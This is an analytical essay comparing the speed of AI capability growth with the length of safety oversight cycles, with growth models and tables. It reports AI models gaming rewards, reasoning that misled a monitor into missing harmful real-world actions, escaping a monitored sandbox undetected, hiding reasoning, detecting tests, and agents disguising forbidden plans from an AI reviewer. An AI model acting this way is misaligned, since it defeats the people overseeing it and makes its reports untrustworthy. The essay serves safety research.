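Containment can start before anyone understands the cause. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its search. Explaining the models' behavior took much longer. In its July report, the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. About six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless. It regretted drawing such strong conclusions from the models' own accounts and said that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the first analysis.

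Even the longer study found no single root cause. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and they hadn't yet examined the January incident in the same depth. METR agreed to independently investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

Published repair times in 2026 range from days to about two months.

| Response | When | How long it took |
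|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid part of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating | February | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic froze changes to the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning | April | About a month |
| OpenAI paused one kind of training after the July incident | Summer | Two weeks |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks | August | Several weeks, with some still paused at the end of the month |
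| AISI suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests | August and September | About eight weeks |

Of these repairs, the one that followed early detection took the least work. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty, so it went back to a version of the model from before this behaviour began. A year earlier, it had not detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training, when a repair can mean redoing much more of the work.

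The April freeze dealt with a backlog that had built up because Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to rule on each flagged task. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks then in use, for faults ranging from ways to cheat to broken instructions, and returned them to use only after fixing them. The faster process still depended on human judgement, and Anthropic later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings.

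Repairs to the tests also interrupt oversight. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests after AI agents in one of its own evaluations acted against real people. By about the end of September, AISI had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its evaluations, and it could resume most of its testing. For up to eight weeks, developers who relied on AISI for the riskiest of these tests would have had to wait or find another tester. Anthropic now also asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is secure, which makes testing safer but adds a step to every cycle.

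To verify a fix, developers need a test that would have caught the original fault. Anthropic recreated elements of the most serious incident in a simulation and tested several models in it. Mythos 5, the model responsible, took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. This suggests improvement, although the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

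It is less clear what the newer models would do on the real internet. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the simulation can't show whether they would recognise a real network and leave it alone. Anthropic's account gives no separate time for this stage, and more time wouldn't necessarily have made the simulation more convincing.

The final decision can take hours. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The group can ask for further evaluation or stronger protections, which sends the model back to an earlier stage. How long the decision takes therefore depends mostly on whether the evidence is good enough.

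The July incidents give a rough idea of how long a cycle takes when it uncovers a serious fault. If METR began its eight-week initial investigation when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, about three and a half months would have passed between the start of Anthropic's search and the end of that investigation. The investigation would have ended about ten months after the January incident. Three to six months therefore seems a reasonable working estimate once somebody has noticed the fault and suitable tests exist. This estimate is based on very few cases, mostly from one company, and excludes any delay before discovery.

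### When a finished cycle teaches little

Developers can complete every stage and still not learn what they need to know. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, and another without them. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than those it had seen between ordinary training runs, so the tests were too imprecise to show that it mattered. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. By September, Anthropic was reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks had been a mistake.

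Evidence from monitoring is also getting weaker. Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They had been tracking these properties in AISI's tests of unreleased models since May.

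*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

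In another test, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45 percent excludes refusals, which made up 64 percent of the model's runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs there.

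AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitoring as a core part of oversight because developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. The institute still considers monitors useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. In its tests, they caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. But it saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse by itself. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

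Written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as inform it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. With the model's reasoning included, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it classified them as harmless based on the model's claim to be in a simulation. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. In another model's incident, the reasoning helped, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it was causing harm. Developers can compare a monitor's verdicts with and without the reasoning, but someone then has to investigate the disagreements.

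Human review may also be becoming less thorough. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code but receiving fewer human review comments per line. The number of comments per line was far lower for accounts that submit code from fleets of automated agents.

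Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention. If a project triples its code and reviewers write the same number of comments, the rate falls by two-thirds even though the reviewers are working no less. Reviewers may also comment less on clean code, or discuss it elsewhere. But if each line needs as much scrutiny as before, spreading the same effort over three times the code still leaves more code unexamined. These projects are public, and reviewers at the leading AI companies may behave differently.

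The evidence about those companies is consistent with this. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised it, corrected it and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that people can do this without understanding the work, and they want companies to continue development only if they can show that understanding. If a developer counts approval as the end of a review, its oversight cycle can appear to get shorter only because its staff are reading less.

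## Comparing the speed of progress with the speed of oversight

A developer who knows how long its oversight cycle takes and how fast capability is growing can calculate how far capability will move while the safety team is at work. If the cycle lasts T months and a capability metric doubles every D months, the metric grows during one cycle by a factor of

step per cycle = 2^(T/D)

An iterative safety plan has the continuity it needs for as long as this factor is no larger than the safety margin.

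Over a six-month cycle, the upper end of the rough estimate for a serious fault, the metric grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, 2.8-fold if it doubles every four months, and 64-fold if it doubles every month. The table shows the growth for other cycle lengths, including ten months, which is roughly how long Anthropic's January incident would have taken from start to finish, counting the months before anyone noticed it.

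| Cycle length | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 2 months | D = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

The size of the step in each cycle depends only on the ratio of the cycle's length to the doubling time. A three-month cycle with a two-month doubling time gives the same 2.8-fold step as a six-month cycle with a four-month doubling time, so a team can keep the step the same size when progress speeds up by shortening its cycle in the same proportion. Shah and colleagues prepare for faster progress partly by favouring safeguards that DeepMind could quickly add to its existing training process.

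A margin M allows a cycle of at most D × log₂ M, where D is the doubling time. A threefold margin allows about eleven months if capability doubles every seven months, just over six months if it doubles every four, and about seven weeks if it doubles every month. Modest revisions to D can therefore change whether a plan passes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. For a six-month cycle, that raises the step from 2.1-fold to between 2.5-fold and 2.8-fold.

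If cycles run one after another, safeguards also have to cover more growth than a single step. Suppose a team studies January's best model and has new safeguards ready in July. Those safeguards must last until the next cycle ends the following January. By then, with a four-month doubling time, the metric will be eight times as high as it was for the model the team studied. Starting a new study every month would reduce this to about 3.4 times, but the company would need enough staff to run six studies at once.

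### The least certain number

Developers know less about the margin than about the other two numbers in the test, partly because they measure growth in a metric, and doubling the metric need not double the danger. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling the time horizon would multiply the odds of completing any given task by about 1.7. If an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours and later models follow curves of the same shape, a model with a 20-hour horizon would succeed 37 percent of the time and one with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 50 percent of the time. Doubling the metric would then raise the danger from one attempt by about a third. Danger can also grow faster than the metric. For example, a four-percentage-point rise in the success rate per step can make a hundred-step task feasible.

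The *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) gives a more extreme case. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually rise to infinity. The time horizon would then double infinitely many times while the AI improved by a finite amount. A developer who relied on that metric alone would conclude that no margin could be wide enough.

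The margin may also shrink as capability grows. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls the pace of progress an imperfect proxy for risk, and argues that going too fast is more dangerous late in a takeoff than early. If so, a 2.8-fold step that was safe one year might not be safe the next, even if T and D stayed the same.

Published plans give little guidance on the usable margin. Shah and colleagues prepare for the next several scales, and say they would almost certainly fail to foresee some major problem if AI went in one step from current chatbots to making all human economic activity obsolete. The usable margin lies somewhere between those two. Anthropic once set a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale, but couldn't establish it by testing.

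A developer could get a partial answer by keeping the safeguards it built for one model and testing them, unchanged, on each stronger model until they fail. If the safeguards still work on a model that scores three times as high, the tests suggest their margin was at least threefold. AISI did something similar in its escape tests, comparing how often Mythos 5.2 and earlier models evaded a monitor. This method measures the margin only after models have exceeded it, and the next set of safeguards may have a different margin.

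### A curve that steepens without a jump

If the doubling time and the margin stay the same, a team's cycle that fits within the margin today will still fit next year. This stops being true when doubling times shrink. Suppose a metric takes four months to double and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The next four doublings take 3.2, 2.56, 2.05 and 1.64 months.

Now give the safety team a fairly short cycle of two months. At first it can finish a cycle well within each doubling. The first four doublings take about 11.8 months and raise the metric sixteenfold, and the fifth is the first to take less time than a cycle. The doubling times add up to 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months, however many of them there are, so the formula for the curve gives an infinite value at month 20:

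A(t) = A₀ (1 − t/20)^(−3.1)

Here A₀ is the starting level and t is the time in months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop describing AI before then, but a safety team could be in trouble much sooner. The table shows how much the metric grows during cycles that start at different times.

| Cycle starts at | Growth in a two-month cycle | Growth in a six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
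| Month 0 | 1.4-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Month 5 | 1.6-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Month 10 | 2.0-fold | 17-fold |
| Month 12 | 2.4-fold | 74-fold |
| Month 14 | 3.5-fold | no finite value |
| Month 16 | 8.6-fold | no finite value |

This curve has no jumps. Even at month 16, the metric is growing by about 2.6 percent a day, though the next two-month cycle will span almost nine times as much capability as the team started with.

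On such a curve, a calculation based on the latest doubling time underestimates growth. At month 10, the latest complete doubling took two and a half months. A team with a six-month cycle that used this figure in the formula would expect 5.3-fold growth, but the actual growth would be 17-fold.

Widening the margin adds little time. With a threefold margin, the team with the two-month cycle is safe for cycles that start before about month 13.3. A tenfold margin extends this to month 16.2, and a hundredfold margin only to month 17.4. A team with a six-month cycle and a threefold margin narrowly fails from the first day.

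The curve would also be hard to recognise in time. After six months the metric has grown 3.0-fold, compared with 2.8-fold if the doubling time had stayed at four months. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, a single measurement could not distinguish the two curves until almost month 12, about when doublings become shorter than the two-month cycle. Many measurements could distinguish them sooner, but forecasters already disagree about how to interpret the ones they have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement over whether the time horizon should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Model could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

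### Where shrinking doubling times come from

The 80 percent figure is an assumption, but the growth equation in DeepMind's plan produces curves of exactly this shape. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Chad Jones, who used it to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Its form for fully automated research is

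dA/dt = k A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

where A is the efficiency of AI software. The exponent γ combines three things. Better software supplies more research effort, which contributes λ. Ideas become harder to find as software improves, which takes away β. The 1 is there because the original law describes percentage growth, and a given percentage of a larger A is a larger amount.

To find how long A takes to double, divide both sides by A^γ and integrate from A to 2A. For any γ other than 1, this gives

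doubling time = (1 − 2^(1−γ)) × A^(1−γ) / (k(γ − 1))

Only the factor A^(1−γ) changes as software improves, so each doubling of A multiplies the doubling time by 2^(1−γ). If γ is 1, that multiplier is 1 and growth is exponential. For each doubling to take 80 percent as long as the last, 2^(1−γ) must equal 0.8, so γ must be about 1.32.

Economists often summarise the two exponents as a returns ratio, r = λ/β. Since γ − 1 equals β(r − 1), doubling times shrink if r is above 1, stay the same if r is 1, and lengthen if r is below 1.

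Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain r as the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. In their example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output goes back in as 2 units of new input, so input grows by 1 percent. When input reaches 400 units, growing by 1 percent takes 4 new units, so output must have doubled to 40. If output has risen to 50, it supplies 5 new units and growth speeds up to 1.25 percent. If output has risen only to 30, growth slows.

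The human population has grown as if r were above 1 for most of recorded history. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, the population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also thought of better ways to farm it.

The returns ratio determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, so r is 1.25. If AI did all the research, those values would make each doubling only about 5 percent shorter than the last. If doublings started at four months, they would fall below two months after a little over three years. With the same r and a β of 1.29, each doubling would be 20 percent shorter than the last, and doublings would fall below two months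 in under a year.

### Is the returns ratio above 1?

Erdil and colleagues based their estimate for chess on Stockfish, a program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent reductions in computing power, and measured research effort by the number of test-game experiments the project completed each day. The estimate's margin of error makes a value of 1 quite possible.

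| Field | Estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, are the only field whose range lies entirely above 1. But for every field except chess, the estimate rests on a single average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing on the subject. Erdil and colleagues warn that a different measure of effort would change the results. A different method can change them too. Dividing Stockfish's growth in efficiency by its growth in testing gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times their better estimate, which is below 1. Research effort may also flow to fields that already look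 promising, which makes it hard to tell how much it contributed to their progress.

None of these fields closely resembles a company whose AI systems do its research. The Stockfish estimate measures effort in experiments, which use computing power, so it doesn't show what many more ideas would achieve with the same computers.

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research group Forethought, adjusted for some of these differences. Better software can make a model capable of new tasks as well as cheaper to run, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. They cite one estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and another range of 0.5 to 2. They gave software research by AI about a 50 percent chance of producing accelerating progress by itself. If AI also designed better chips, and robots built the factories to make them, they put the chance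 at about 90 percent, because the r values of the separate loops add up. Building factories takes longer than rewriting software, so the fuller loop may start more slowly. These probabilities leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

The figures are less precise than they look. The estimate of 1.2 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* A LessWrong reader objected that many of that paper's inputs were little better than guesses. For one important quantity, half of the inputs came from asking five employees of AI companies.

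The AI Futures Model focuses on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. It compares how quickly AI's taste improves with how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's boost to software research would take 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent each took less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. Doubling times therefore shrank at least as fast as in the 80 percent example in between 17 and 38 percent of simulations, although these track AI's boost to research and not a capability metric. In the full model, growing computing power and better automated coding also speed up progress, so it can be fast even where taste alone would not sustain it.

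METR's model is deliberately more conservative. It assumes that AI never automates all of the research, and that extra labour adds much less than extra computing power. If AI did take over all the labour on a fixed stock of chips, the midpoints of METR's ranges would imply an r of about a third. Even without full automation, AI software became at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035 in most of METR's simulations, and ten million times as efficient in some. Over nine years, those gains mean average doubling times of about 11 months and 5 months. In a six-month cycle, software efficiency would rise between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold, and computing power would grow too. That is about as demanding as the present pace, so this is the most reassuring forecast for anyone with an iterative safety plan. METR acknowledges that it probably can't test the model on past data, because AI did little of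 the research before 2025.

More recent evidence has changed forecasts of when automation will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and inferred that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive, probably in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They wrote the update quickly and say it may contain errors. Their inference concerns how much AI helps now, and doesn't establish whether r is above 1, which would mean that each further improvement comes sooner than the last.

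The available estimates leave both possibilities open, and roughly even odds seem reasonable for software alone. An r below 1 would not by itself ensure that a safety team could keep up. Suppose automation cut the doubling time to one month, and each doubling then took 6 percent longer than the last, as the Stockfish exponents imply. Each of the first twelve doublings would be shorter than a two-month cycle, and together they would take about 17 months.

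### Why the steep part may not come

The simplified equation ignores that AI researchers would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. In METR's simulations, the fastest automation leaves each human or AI coder with much less computing power than today. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found that he could remove the explosive growth from Davidson's earlier model by assuming that extra researchers working in parallel add very little, or that a few difficult tasks delay everything else. He thought the settings this required didn't match what economists observe, though he conceded that a hundred million AI workers might run into unprecedented bottlenecks.

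Training runs and experiments also take time. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so training runs and experiments might keep getting faster as AI improves. This is plausible for experiments that researchers can shrink, but less convincing for those that only work at full scale.

Davidson and colleagues accept that any period of acceleration eventually ends, as returns diminish near a limit and the curve flattens into an S. How soon that happens matters for oversight. In the 80 percent example, the team with a two-month cycle and a threefold margin first fails during a cycle in which the metric rises from about 30 times its starting level to about 90 times. A limit above that range would come too late to prevent this failure.

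Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. By Amdahl's law, any tasks people still had to do would limit the speed-up, and progress would stop accelerating until AI could do more of them.

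Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Their main argument is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They want institutions to find out which of these delays they can safely shorten. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet and emphasised how slowly safety-critical fields adopt new methods.

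Slow adoption is a good reason to expect some harms to grow more slowly than capability. If a faulty model can hurt patients only after hospitals adopt it, and adoption takes five years, regulators have five years to find the fault. For such harms, a developer should compare the oversight cycle with the speed of adoption, and the step per cycle may be small even when D is one month. The argument is weaker for misuse, because one capable attacker can do great damage with a model that most organisations do not yet use.

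The argument from slow adoption is even weaker inside an AI company, where researchers can use a new model without waiting for hospitals, customers or regulators. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code while much of the economy was still working out how to use such tools. The loop that shortens doubling times depends on this internal use, as do risks such as an AI sabotaging the research it carries out. Slow adoption elsewhere might reduce the revenue that pays for new chips, but it doesn't stop a company from using a finished model to develop the next one.

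Habits can slow AI companies down, just as they do other organisations. Human review did this at Anthropic. But review is also part of oversight, so a company that removes this bottleneck by having people review less speeds up progress and weakens its oversight.

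## Judging whether AI can speed up oversight enough

A company can also relieve the review bottleneck by having AI do more of the reviewing, and the strongest defence of the continuity premise relies on this possibility. Suppose a company's safety staff used to do 100 person-years of work for each year of capability progress, and AI then speeds up research until the same progress takes a month. If AI also lets the company do the equivalent of 100 person-years of safety work in that month, progress looks abrupt in calendar time, but each step still gets as much safety work as before.

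This is why Shah and colleagues think DeepMind's plan can still work if AI progress accelerates sharply. They expect AI first to assist safety researchers and then to take over increasingly complex tasks, until it does "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They also expect risk to be higher during the transition, because people will have to make decisions quickly while handing over the work.

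The defence depends on four conditions. Developers need AI overseers they can trust, and people need to be able to check the results. AI has to automate safety research about as well as it automates capability research. Companies and governments have to reach decisions in time.

A company also has to give safety research its share of the AI labour. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to pace AI development, points out that safety research uses the same chips that serve customers and train stronger models. If a company's AI workforce grows a hundredfold and all the new workers go into capability research, the same amount of safety work has to cover far more progress than before.

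### Ten days that only people can do

Suppose an oversight cycle takes 60 days, and 10 of those days go on work that only people can do, such as deciding whether the evidence is good enough. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the other 50 days shrink to 5, and the cycle takes 15 days. That is a fourfold gain. Faster AI adds less and less after that, and even if it did its part instantly, the cycle would still take 10 days, so the gain can never exceed sixfold. If AI speeds up its part of the work by a factor s, then

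cycle length = 10 + 50/s days

Suppose that AI also speeds up capability research tenfold. Progress is then ten times as fast but the cycle is only four times as fast, so each cycle sees 2.5 times as many capability doublings. The table assumes a doubling time of 120 days before AI helps, and applies the same speed-up to capability research and to AI's part of oversight.

| Speed-up from AI | Cycle length | Doubling time | Step per cycle |
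|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 120 days | 1.4-fold |
| 2 times | 35 days | 60 days | 1.5-fold |
| 5 times | 20 days | 24 days | 1.8-fold |
| 10 times | 15 days | 12 days | 2.4-fold |
| 20 times | 12.5 days | 6 days | 4.2-fold |
| 50 times | 11 days | 2.4 days | 24-fold |

A threefold safety margin would be enough until the speed-up reached about 14 times.

If capability research doubles in speed, the oversight cycle has to shrink to 30 days to keep the step the same size, so AI has to do its part 2.5 times as fast. If capability research became five times as fast, AI would have to do its part 25 times as fast, and at six times, it would have to do it instantly. METR estimated a speed-up of about two for Anthropic, so at the current pace the defence requires a gain that AI could plausibly deliver.

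Capability research has slow parts too. If training runs and large experiments make up a sixth of it and AI can't shorten them, capability research can't speed up more than sixfold either, and oversight could keep pace. Whether it does depends on which kind of work has the larger share that AI can't speed up. Companies can shorten many of the slow parts of capability research by buying more chips, but the slow part of oversight is mostly human attention, which is probably harder to expand.

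Hiring more reviewers would help if they could divide the work. A company could also let AI make the final judgements, which would remove the limit but also the human check.

The time people need could just as easily grow. If AI produces three times as much evidence and people need 30 days to read it, speeding up everything else tenfold gives a 35-day cycle, less than twice as fast as the original. Anthropic already reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

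Ten days is also optimistic if anyone outside the company has a say. METR planned eight weeks for just the initial stage of its investigation into Anthropic's incidents, and governments usually take longer to make rules. Anthropic notes that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. A regulator could shorten its part by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify going ahead, but someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

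### Each generation checks the next

If people can't review everything, they need AI overseers they can trust. One way to get them is bootstrapping, in which developers use the previous, already aligned generation of AI to judge the new one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a full version of this plan, based partly on a 2025 essay by Carlsmith. Developers first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps people work out how to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about whether Agent 1 is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps with Agent 2 in the same way, and people hand over more of the research with each generation.

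Continuity in inputs helps because if Agent 1 is only slightly more capable than Agent 0, Agent 0 may be able to do the research needed to align it. But smaller steps mean more handovers, and all of them have to succeed. If each of 20 handovers had an independent 98 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 67 percent. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number, so it makes the plan safer only if each handover becomes less than half as likely to fail.

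Shah and colleagues say a handover could fail if a misaligned judge colludes with the system it is judging by choosing not to report bad behaviour. They think bootstrapping works well in their first line of defence, which is to prevent misalignment. It is less useful in their second, which is to limit the damage if an AI is misaligned anyway, because there a developer can't simply assume that the judge is trustworthy. Anthropic raises a related worry that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

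Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested one such handover in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

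That result is encouraging for 60 hours' work. However, the models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a difference of about seven weeks' progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The experiment also covered only faults that people already knew how to test for, so it is stronger evidence about whether AI can carry out a handover that people have specified than about whether AI can tell when a handover has failed.

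### Safety work that AI already does well

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open question in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method.

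If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents put in ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap. Their advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than better work per hour, although the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close. A large supply of cheap, adequate AI researchers would be enough for the defence, even if they were no better than human ones. A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the ones developers most need to oversee.

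Chen and colleagues got results that transferred better. Their agents, which ran on Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten kinds, and on all seven the agents found a better method than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. The agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

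The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had one attempt and the agents' score was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues accept this, and see their results as support for having people choose the tests, AI search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

About 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. None of these attempts produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluations themselves.

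Attacking safeguards to find their weaknesses also seems to automate well. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target of finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It aimed to do this by January 2027 and had only moderate confidence of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that the company met the target in October with an automated system, which it had compared with bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards. The task suits AI because an attacker can usually tell immediately whether an attack has worked.

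AI code review has had more modest success. Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before the company merges it. Anthropic ran this reviewer on older code changes and found that it would have spotted about one in three of the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds to human review. To replace human reviewers with Claude, the company would also need to know how often Claude misses bugs that people normally catch.

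Whether oversight keeps up also depends on how much code there is to review. If serious bugs had increased eightfold, in proportion to the code each Anthropic engineer merges, and the reviewer caught a third of them, more than five times as many as before would still get through. The true increase in bugs may be much smaller, because Claude's code has improved. But a reviewer that gets better every year can still fall behind if the amount of code to review grows too quickly.

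### Judgements with no score

In almost all of these successes, a test could show whether a method had worked. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of safety research has no such test. In capability research, a team can train a model, measure it on a benchmark, change something and try again. A safety team can't test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so it tests for things like honesty in safer settings and has to judge what the results imply about the dangerous one. Chan and colleagues likewise think safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

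Even where good tests exist, they may become slower. Chen and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes to train each model, so five agents could test about 150 methods in two days. They expect some harder faults to appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each method took three days to test, the same five agents would need about three months to test 150 methods. More computers would let the company run more tests at once, but Chen and colleagues worry that slower tests could cause alignment to improve more slowly than capability.

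Bowkis and colleagues think AI's mistakes in safety research will be harder to find than people's. One reason is Wentworth's point that training on human approval favours mistakes people overlook. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent designing a test for scheming might put the word "scheming" in a file name, which would let the model detect the test. Eventually the research may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

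The errors may also be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a company starts with a 50 percent probability of scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the probability is about 5 percent, fifty times as high. A company that treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper were careful and would be correct if the theory were right. If the same AI wrote and reviewed all the papers, the review might not reveal the problem.

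A wrong but convincing assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Later work usually corrects bad research, but in this case the correction would come too late. This is more dangerous than AI and people failing to find a way to align the next model, because then they would at least know they had failed and could stop.

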